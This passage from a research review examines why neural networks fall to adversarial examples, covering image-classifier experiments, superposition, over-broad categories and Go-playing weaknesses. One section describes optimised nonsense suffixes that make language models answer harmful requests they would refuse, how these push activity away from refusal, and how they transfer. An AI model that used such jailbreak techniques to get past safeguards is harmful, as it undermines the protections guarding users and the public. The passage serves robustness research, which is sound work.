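A small change to the example shows what might happen as learners improve. Instead of one faint signal, there are now many, each with the right sign only 70% of the time. The most accurate classifier takes a vote of all the signals, weighting each by its log odds of being right. The strong signal gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and each faint signal gets ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

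A weak learner that detects only two of the faint signals can't do better than follow the strong one, because two faint votes add up to about 1.7, too little to overrule it. This learner scores 90% with or without an attack. A learner that detects three faint signals has votes worth about 2.5, enough to overrule the strong signal when all three agree. Its ordinary accuracy rises to 91%, but its accuracy under attack falls to zero, because the attacker can flip all three. With 25 faint signals, ordinary accuracy reaches 99% and accuracy under attack is still zero.

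If this account is right, scale alone will not make networks robust. A larger network or a longer training run finds more predictive patterns, but ordinary training does not favour the robust ones.

The account makes a weaker prediction than the example suggests, because a better learner may also find more robust patterns, and these could outweigh the fragile ones. It predicts only that ordinary scaling won't reliably make models more robust, so robustness could improve, worsen or stay the same. Howe and colleagues' uneven results for language models without adversarial training fit this prediction, but so would many other results. The gains from scaling up adversarial training support the account somewhat better, since that training penalises fragile patterns. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change which features a network can learn from.

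### Taking fragile features out of the training data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a training set that contained only robust features. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

They began by training a robust classifier with adversarial training. Its last hidden layer turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers *g*(*x*), which are the features this classifier uses. For each training picture *x*, they took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

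‖*g*(*x*ᵣ) − *g*(*x*)‖₂

The robust classifier represents the resulting picture *x*ᵣ much as it represents *x*, and *x*ᵣ is given *x*'s label. Features that the robust classifier ignores should come from the random starting picture, so they should be unrelated to the label. The control was a second dataset, built in the same way from the hidden layer of an ordinary classifier.

They then trained new networks on both datasets without adversarial training. In the tests, ε limits the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

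| How the network learned | Ordinary pictures | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. This is hard to explain if the architecture or training algorithm makes networks fragile regardless of the data they learn from.

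Harsher tests gave much less favourable results. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an attack that can change every pixel value by 8/255, a total change of up to about 1.7. A network trained on the robust dataset scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used half that limit with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and also found little robustness, with 12.37% accuracy in one case. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust datasets still contain non-robust features. If so, the method only partly separates robust from non-robust features, and the dataset supports the account less strongly than the original figures suggest.

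### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The other main experiment is more convincing. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and chose a target class for each training picture. They perturbed each picture slightly, with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the classifier would assign it to the target class, and then changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal pictures with wrong labels.

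They trained a network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on clean pictures with correct labels. They chose the target classes at random in one version and shifted each class to the next in the other, so that every dog was labelled "frog". They also used a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
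|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

The version with the fixed rule is more informative because the visible contents of its training pictures consistently mismatch their labels. The pictures labelled "frog" all show dogs, so a network that learned only from the visible contents would call a real dog a frog. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly, so it must have learned to classify them from the perturbations.

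The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures and help to predict their class. If they instead exploited glitches peculiar to the original classifier, the new network could learn to respond to those glitches but could not use them to recognise clean pictures of frogs, where they would not appear.

The same idea explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar pictures should pick up similar fragile features, so a perturbation that changes those features should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

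Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment to five sets of medical images and reports useful non-robust features there too.

### Other readings of the mislabelled pictures

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A small perturbation can't reverse it, but can raise it slightly in every picture that gets the label "cat". Because the labels are random, the feature's original values cancel out on average, and the slight increase remains as a weak but genuine clue to the label. Goh found that this could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

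*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply, points out that the fixed rule avoids this problem. Under that rule, the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, so learning from them would lower the score. The lower accuracies from that version are therefore the ones to rely on.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the perturbations are unnecessary. A network trained on unaltered pictures, all of them mislabelled, still learned to classify real ones. On this view, the original experiment is a special case of learning from a model's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their explanation covers this case too. A mediocre classifier might call a horse a frog because the background is green, and a second network could learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs, which often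 helps it classify real pictures.

That reply answers the doubt about whether the new network learned something useful. But Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not limited to invisible patterns, so we can't learn much from the experiment about what the fragile features are. They may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

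### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the worked example, becoming robust lowers ordinary accuracy by nine points. In Ilyas and colleagues' own experiment, adversarial training lowers it by about four. They also built a mathematical model in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is exact.

In the model, the pictures in each class form a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have centres *μ* and −*μ* and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the pictures vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier outputs

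sign(*x*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *μ*)

The inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which pictures vary little, because a small difference there is strong evidence about the class. If the class centres are equally far apart in two directions, and the pictures have a standard deviation of 1 in one and 0.1 in the other, the classifier weights the second 100 times as heavily. The attacker can change a picture equally far in any direction, so the attacker changes it where the classifier is most sensitive. Adversarial training in effect blends Σ with a matrix that treats all directions equally. This makes the classifier less sensitive in the low-variance directions, but it also uses less of the evidence they carry.

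Robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on that data still finds a different classifier, which is accurate but fragile.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2025) proved a similar result for a small convolutional network. Their artificial images consist of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, just as a cat's ears might appear in only one or two places in a picture. Many more contain a weak feature that looks like noise. The network could reach almost zero error using either feature alone, but with ordinary training it mainly learns the weak one because it appears in so many patches. Adversarial training suppresses the learning of the weak feature and strengthens that of the robust one.

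The proof covers only a two-layer network and data that meet convenient assumptions, so it is modest evidence about large networks. It does show that training can favour fragile features even when they don't improve accuracy. In real pictures, these features can sometimes reduce accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust classifiers beat standard ones, and argues that non-robust features misled the standard ones. This makes the problem look more fixable, since developers would not always have to sacrifice accuracy for robustness. But they would still have to change what training rewards, which scale alone doesn't do.

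### Attacks that carry no features

Some adversarial examples exploit useful features, but *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs others that apparently do not.

A standard attack adjusts a picture so that a classifier *f* assigns it to a target class. Nakkiran added a second goal, which was that ten other networks should still give the correct answer. Each step tries to reduce

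L(*f*, *x′*, target) + average over *i* of L(*fᵢ*, *x′*, *y*)

where L is a network's error, *y* is the correct label and the *fᵢ* are the ten other networks. They have the same architecture as *f* and learned from the same pictures, but started from different random weights. If all these networks rely on much the same features, the attack has to fool *f* without changing those features.

Nakkiran's attack worked almost as often as the standard attack, but the images it produced were useless for training another network. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10, with the change to each pixel value limited to 8/255.

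| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the mislabelled results | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row repeats Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with each label moved to the next class. The network trained on Nakkiran's pictures scored below chance because it learned what a person would learn from them. On clean pictures, it chose the class after the correct one 75.9% of the time.

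Nakkiran also found that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black pictures (every pixel −1) from all-white ones (every pixel +1), with a little random noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this and withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network was trained to match nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of just 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Fitting the wrong labels seems to have forced the network's output to change steeply, much as Bubeck and Sellke's theorem would suggest.

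Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that another network learned nothing from them, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

This reply is fair, but it narrows the account, because some vulnerability must then have another source, such as overfitting or interference between overlapping features, the rival account based on superposition. Nakkiran also objected that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data and differs only elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by definition, so the experiments support the account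 better than the definition does.

### How many attacks use features?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks use real features rather than bugs in one particular network. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starts and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation affects the copies about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it exploits a bug in the target alone.

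On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of very small perturbations exploited bugs, while most successful perturbations above a certain size changed features. Adversarial training protected networks well against attacks that exploited bugs, and attackers needed much larger perturbations, around 32/255, to substantially change the features those networks used.

Crawford and colleagues found further support for the distinction between bugs and features by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring adversarial pictures. About 95% of those from a standard attack still fooled the network, but about 86% of those made to avoid transferring to other networks went back to the correct class. A bug, unlike a feature, seems to need a precise arrangement of pixels.

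The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, and it would count a feature that only the target had learned as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuous range between the two kinds. Still, the feature account applies least well to the smallest perturbations, which is awkward because those first made adversarial examples so puzzling.

### Features that other kinds of training cannot use

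All the experiments so far involve supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to a network trained another way.

Li and colleagues tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, masked modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They built robust and non-robust versions of the datasets as Ilyas and colleagues had, trained a network on each version with each method, and then fitted a simple classifier on what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of the same method with natural pictures, and took the lowest result across all four methods.

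| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With supervised learning alone, the two kinds of feature look almost equally useful on CIFAR-10, at 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method and contain little information about the pictures. Attacks also depended on the learning method, transferring well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

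This hardly matters for explaining why supervised classifiers fail, because an attacker only needs the target to use a feature, whether or not other networks could use it. But it is a serious problem for the broader claim that the fragile features are in the data for any good learner to find. Language models learn mainly by predicting text and KataGo learns by playing itself, so results from labelled pictures may not apply well to either.

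### Do strings of text act as features?

Some attacks on language models add a suffix of apparent nonsense to a request that the model would normally refuse, and the model then answers it. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that these suffixes act as features, much as perturbations of images do.

Researchers used only harmless examples to optimise suffixes that produce a harmless style of answer, such as a structured list. Some of these suffixes also made models comply with harmful requests. Other suffixes, optimised to break the models' safeguards, sometimes gave answers to harmless requests a recognisable style, such as constant repetition. So a suffix that looks like nonsense can have a consistent effect on a model's answers.

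The evidence for language models is less complete than for vision. On one of the two main models, a suffix that reliably produced poems barely affected refusals, so not every strong stylistic feature gets past the safeguards. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that not all of their attack suffixes produced a style they could recognise. More importantly, they did not run an equivalent of the mislabelled-picture experiment to test whether a new model could learn something useful about ordinary text from the suffixes alone. Without that test, "feature" means only something that steers the model consistently, which is weaker than what Ilyas and colleagues showed.

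In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what suffixes do inside models. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and used each model's refusal direction, which is the average internal activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The suffixes that worked on many requests were mainly those that pushed the activity strongly away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would work on both, and explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

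This explains how a suffix succeeds but not why that particular string has that effect. The effect could come from a pattern that normally accompanies harmless requests, which would fit the feature account, or from accidental interference inside the network.

If models share fragile features, suffixes made for different models should have similar internal effects. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports some evidence of this, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Suffixes from different source models overlapped by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text, on a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). Some of this overlap is expected because all the suffixes serve the same purpose.

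Evidence on transfer is mixed. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that attacks transfer more often between models with similar internal representations, as the account predicts. However, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found only one suffix out of 100 generated that worked well across many requests, and reports that suffixes that also transferred between models were hard to find. If most suffixes exploited features that all models learn, transferable suffixes should be easy to find. It seems more likely that text attacks, like Nakkiran's and the standard image attacks taken together, exploit both features and bugs.

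None of this work is about prompt injections in plain language. Unlike a faint statistical pattern, an instruction in an email is as easy for a person to read as for a model. The account applies only loosely to such attacks, in that text that reads like an instruction usually is one the model should follow, and an attacker can exploit that regularity.

### Shortcuts in Go

The strict form of this account fits Go badly. Perfect play in Go can't be exploited, unlike the most accurate possible classifier in the worked example. One player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player gets at least the best result it can guarantee against every opponent, including one that has studied its habits. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance.

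KataGo is not perfect, and a finite network may have to lose some ordinary strength to handle unusual positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept such a loss when they trained KataGo on a larger share of adversarial games. But the loss would come from the limits of the network or its training, not from Go itself.

The attacks also work differently in vision and Go. An attacker in vision changes the fragile pattern without changing the correct answer. Go attackers can only make legal moves, which change the position itself, so they steer the game into a position where a normally reliable sign is wrong.

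This looser idea of a shortcut fits Go much better. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer gives the example of telling real eyes from false ones. A false eye looks like an eye but doesn't help keep a group alive. As a quick test, players look at the four points diagonally next to the eye. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false, and otherwise it is usually real.

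An eye can be false even when Black has stones directly above, below, left and right of the empty point. Suppose White holds the upper-right and lower-left corners and Black holds the other two. Black's upper and left stones connect through the upper-left corner, and the lower and right stones connect through the lower-right corner, but nothing nearby connects the two groups. White can fill the other liberties of one group until the empty point is its last. Black then has to fill the point to save that group, or White will play there and capture it, and either way the eye is gone.

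The rule fails on a shape called a two-headed dragon, in which Black's stones form a ring containing two of these empty points, and White has stones both inside and outside the ring. The two points divide the ring into halves that each touch both points, so each half still has two liberties after White fills all the others. A White stone on either point would have no liberties and would capture nothing. The ring is therefore permanently safe, although the rule counts both eyes as false.

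Ilyas and colleagues would call the corner count a useful feature, because it agrees with the truth in nearly all ordinary games. It is not robust if the attacker can play any legal sequence of moves that leads to a ring. Wu thinks KataGo's network relies on patterns like this, which are mostly right but fail on loops. Loops are rare in ordinary games, so more of these games would keep confirming the rule, and a network could become much stronger at ordinary Go without learning a better one.

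Wu offers the corner count as an illustration, though, and has not shown that KataGo's network uses it. It also can't explain the cyclic attack, because counting corners makes a safe ring look dead, whereas KataGo loses because it rates a doomed ring as safe. A different shortcut must cause that error, perhaps one for counting liberties.

People can make the same mistake about two-headed dragons at first, but Wu says they usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it. KataGo's network has been much slower to learn about loops. Tseng and colleagues conclude from their attacks that Go programs still don't represent cyclic shapes properly, even after adversarial training on many examples where those shapes decide the game. A preference for predictive shortcuts explains why a network would learn a rule that ignores loops, but not why the rule is so hard to replace once training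 includes the exceptions.

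## Crowded representations and over-broad categories

The feature account traces fragility to patterns in the training data, while two more recent accounts trace it to the network itself. In one, the network packs so many features into the same space that they interfere with each other. In the other, the network's categories are so broad that almost any picture is close to one it would classify as a cat with high confidence.

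### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose each feature has its own direction in that space, and a stronger feature moves the point further along it. The next layer can then measure a feature by taking the dot product of the point with the feature's direction. If all the directions are at right angles, each measurement depends on only one feature. But a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them.

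Take a classifier that stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, using these directions:

*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (0, 1), *v*₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

The dot products are *v*₁ · *v*₂ = 0, *v*₁ · *v*₃ = 0.71 and *v*₂ · *v*₃ = −0.71. If the input contains evidence *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ for the three classes, the readings are

- class 1: *a*₁ + 0.71*a*₃
- class 2: *a*₂ − 0.71*a*₃
- class 3: *a*₃ + 0.71*a*₁ − 0.71*a*₂

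The extra terms are interference. Raising *a*₁ by 0.1 and lowering *a*₂ by 0.1 raises the reading for class 3 by 0.14, even though the evidence for class 3 has not changed.

An attacker can use this to change the classifier's answer. Suppose the input favours class 2, and the attacker may change each amount of evidence by up to 0.06.

| | Evidence before | Evidence after | Reading before | Reading after |
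|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.502 |
| Class 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.498 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.003 |

The input still contains more evidence for class 2, but the classifier now chooses class 1. With three dimensions and no overlap, each reading would equal the evidence for its class. The attacker would then have to change the evidence for classes 1 and 2 by more than 0.1 each, which would make class 1 the right answer.

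Networks can usually tolerate overlap because most features are absent from any given input, and a layer can filter out readings below a threshold. An attacker can get past the threshold by increasing many features slightly at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, increasing each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. The attacker can repeat this at the next layer.

Networks normally represent more features than they have dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, while the language model Llama 3 8B scores over 128,000 possible next tokens using 4,096.

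### Toy networks and ResNet18

*Toy Models of Superposition* reported that small networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended that experiment by training 30 networks to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 10% to 100% of the time, because networks overlap features more when those features rarely occur together.

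Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the original paper's attack. Under a more standard attack, vulnerability dipped clearly at one point, where the networks had arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

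Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect rather than create it, because rarer features leave fewer routes for an attack. The adversarially trained networks showed the same trend.

Real networks are harder to study because nobody has a list of their features. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. However, a robust network's activity could also vary in fewer directions, which would make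 it easier to reconstruct however much the network's features overlap.

They also found that attacked pictures activate more features. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, although it had a larger effect in the earliest layers. Interference would produce the first result, but the second suggests that the pattern depends heavily on the attack.

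The bigger problem is that Gorton and Lewis cannot change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes, as they acknowledge. In ResNet18 they could only compare networks that differed in robustness and estimate the superposition in each. That comparison can't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable.

### Some robust networks have more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to make networks give up features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it often fails. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features,

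*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity. Ten equally active features give *F* = 10, and *F* falls towards 1 as a single feature dominates.

Adversarial training raised *F* on two-class tasks, in some cases doubling it, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the deep layers increased up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks without it have to reduce the number of features they use.

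This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and so had less capacity to spare. The two teams also measured different things. *F* counts features without measuring how much they overlap, so a robust network could have more features but less harmful overlap. The superposition account could then still hold, but its simplest prediction, that robust networks have fewer features, would be wrong.

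### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the overlaps exactly. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because they knew the rule, they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct answer.

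They proved that the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence *i* in proportion to

*v*ᵢ · (*w*_target − *w*_source)

where *v*ᵢ is the direction that stores that piece of evidence and the *w*s are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. In the three-class example, an attack from class 2 to class 1 should change the evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The irrelevant third class changes most. If *v*₃ were (0.71, 0.71) instead, its share would be zero. Both arrangements put three features in two dimensions, but only one of them helps this attacker.

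Standard gradient-based attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes score 0). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table shows accuracy under attack as the layer became more crowded.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
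| Layer with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

This is good evidence that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

They then trained a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Just before the output they inserted a narrow layer with two, three, five or ten dimensions. An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the scores of unrelated classes, for example by lowering "horse" and raising "ship". The overlaps between class directions should predict these side effects. The last column below gives the correlation between predicted and actual side effects, excluding the original and target classes. The attacker could change each colour value by 2/255.

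| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlations support the theory, but the accuracies under attack are hard to reconcile with it. Giving every class its own dimension eliminated the attacks in the artificial task but barely helped in the vision transformer. With ten dimensions, the transformer's class directions hardly overlap, yet the attack still works on most pictures.

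Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures fell with ordinary accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. That seems right, but crowding in this layer can't be the main cause either. It influences which attack works best, while something earlier in the network keeps attacks possible. That could be superposition among features nobody has identified, or something else.

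### Why the same attack fools two networks

Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose feature directions have the same relative arrangement have the same best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which features occurred together in the training data. Training tends to separate features that often appear together, because those would interfere most. When the features were unrelated, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all of them, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

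Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to fragile patterns that networks learn from similar data. The two explanations are difficult to separate because in both, the data determine what the networks have in common. One advantage of superposition is that it might also explain Nakkiran's attacks that fool only one network, since those attacks could exploit overlaps that arise by chance rather than from the data.

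The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in general deep networks or whether it is necessary. The vision transformer results suggest the same caution.

### Categories that fill the space of pictures

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for the class "cat" as every possible picture that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Most possible pictures look like static, and a network may confidently label some of them "cat".

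To sample this set, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the network's confidence passes 90%. They repeat this from many starting points and measure how the resulting pictures vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the pictures along their principal directions. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, *d* is 10. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

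| Network | Numbers in each picture | Dimension of the network's category | Dimension of natural pictures in a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches pictures to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure uses the distances from each picture to its two nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 2⁻ᵈ, so the distances give an estimate of *d*. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples. It still gave a dimension of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's categories, compared with about 20 for natural pictures.

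Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. There are exponentially many pictures that the network confidently classifies as cats but a person would not. CLIP's category for a string of gibberish was about as large as its category for "a photo of a bedroom". However, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6 between picture and text, while real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a vague description. Their samples are therefore better evidence about optimised noise than about the pictures CLIP normally processes.

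A category that extends in almost every direction should be close to almost every picture. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise for a category shaped like a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

where *R* is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term shrinks as the category gains dimensions. For pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

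That is a large drop, but a standard CIFAR-10 attack, which changes each value by at most 8/255, has a squared length of only about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but doesn't fully explain why such small attacks succeed. The distance measured in real networks fell much further, towards zero for the highest-dimensional categories.

### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

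Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study. As accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 70%, the dimension of the categories fell from about 3,060 to about 250. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

Nearly all the pictures sampled from these categories looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks looked like real objects. One network that classifies 71% of attacked pictures correctly produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from categories with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. A network that classifies 43% correctly produced only noise, and its categories had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016.

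The sampling method may create part of this correlation. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. A fragile network reaches that point after a slight change, so its samples are still mostly noise and inevitably have a high dimension. A robust network requires a much larger change, so its samples retain less of the original noise. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily the network can be fooled, which is what it is supposed to explain.

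The definition of dimension is also a problem. If a network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, a picture above the 90% threshold can change slightly in any direction and stay above it. The category is therefore 3,072-dimensional in the strict mathematical sense, even for a robust network. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, which is useful but not quite the same as the category's dimension.

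None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce this dimension. A better test would be to reduce it directly, without showing the network any attacks, and see whether robustness improves. Until someone does that, over-broad categories look to me more like a good description of fragile classifiers than an established cause of their fragility.

The two accounts are compatible. If features overlap inside a network, many strange combinations of pixels could produce the activity that normally means "cat", making the category too broad. Superposition could therefore cause the broad categories, although neither team has shown this connection.

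### Does a wider network have more room?

If the number of features stayed fixed, a wider network could spread them out and become more robust. In the artificial task, for example, accuracy under attack was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

A larger network may use the extra room to learn more features instead. Stevinson and colleagues expect this in language models, because internet text contains a long tail of rare concepts that help predict it. They note that larger models need larger sparse autoencoders, which suggests the number of features grows with the model. They conjecture that superposition remains relevant at any scale, but leave open how the arrangement of features changes.

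Robustness might improve somewhat even if the number of features grew in step with width. At four classes per dimension, increasing the width from two to five raised accuracy under attack from 11.1% to 33.5%. So we can't draw a firm prediction about scale from the superposition account until someone can measure how many features a larger network adds and how it arranges them. The uneven effects of size on language models are compatible with both the superposition account and the feature account.

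Bereska and colleagues found that wide networks responded to adversarial training by adding features, which narrow networks lacked the capacity to do. This could help explain why larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training in Howe and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has checked whether those models gained features in the same way.

The over-broad category account gives less reason to expect ordinary scaling to help. CLIP was trained on a massive collection of pictures and text, and its categories still filled most of the available space. Higher resolution seems to widen the gap, since it adds thousands of dimensions to the network's categories while natural pictures stay at about 20. Scale should help only if the training also narrows the categories, as adversarial training appears to do. Even then, the most robust networks' categories have roughly 25 times as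 many dimensions as natural ones.

### Evidence from language models

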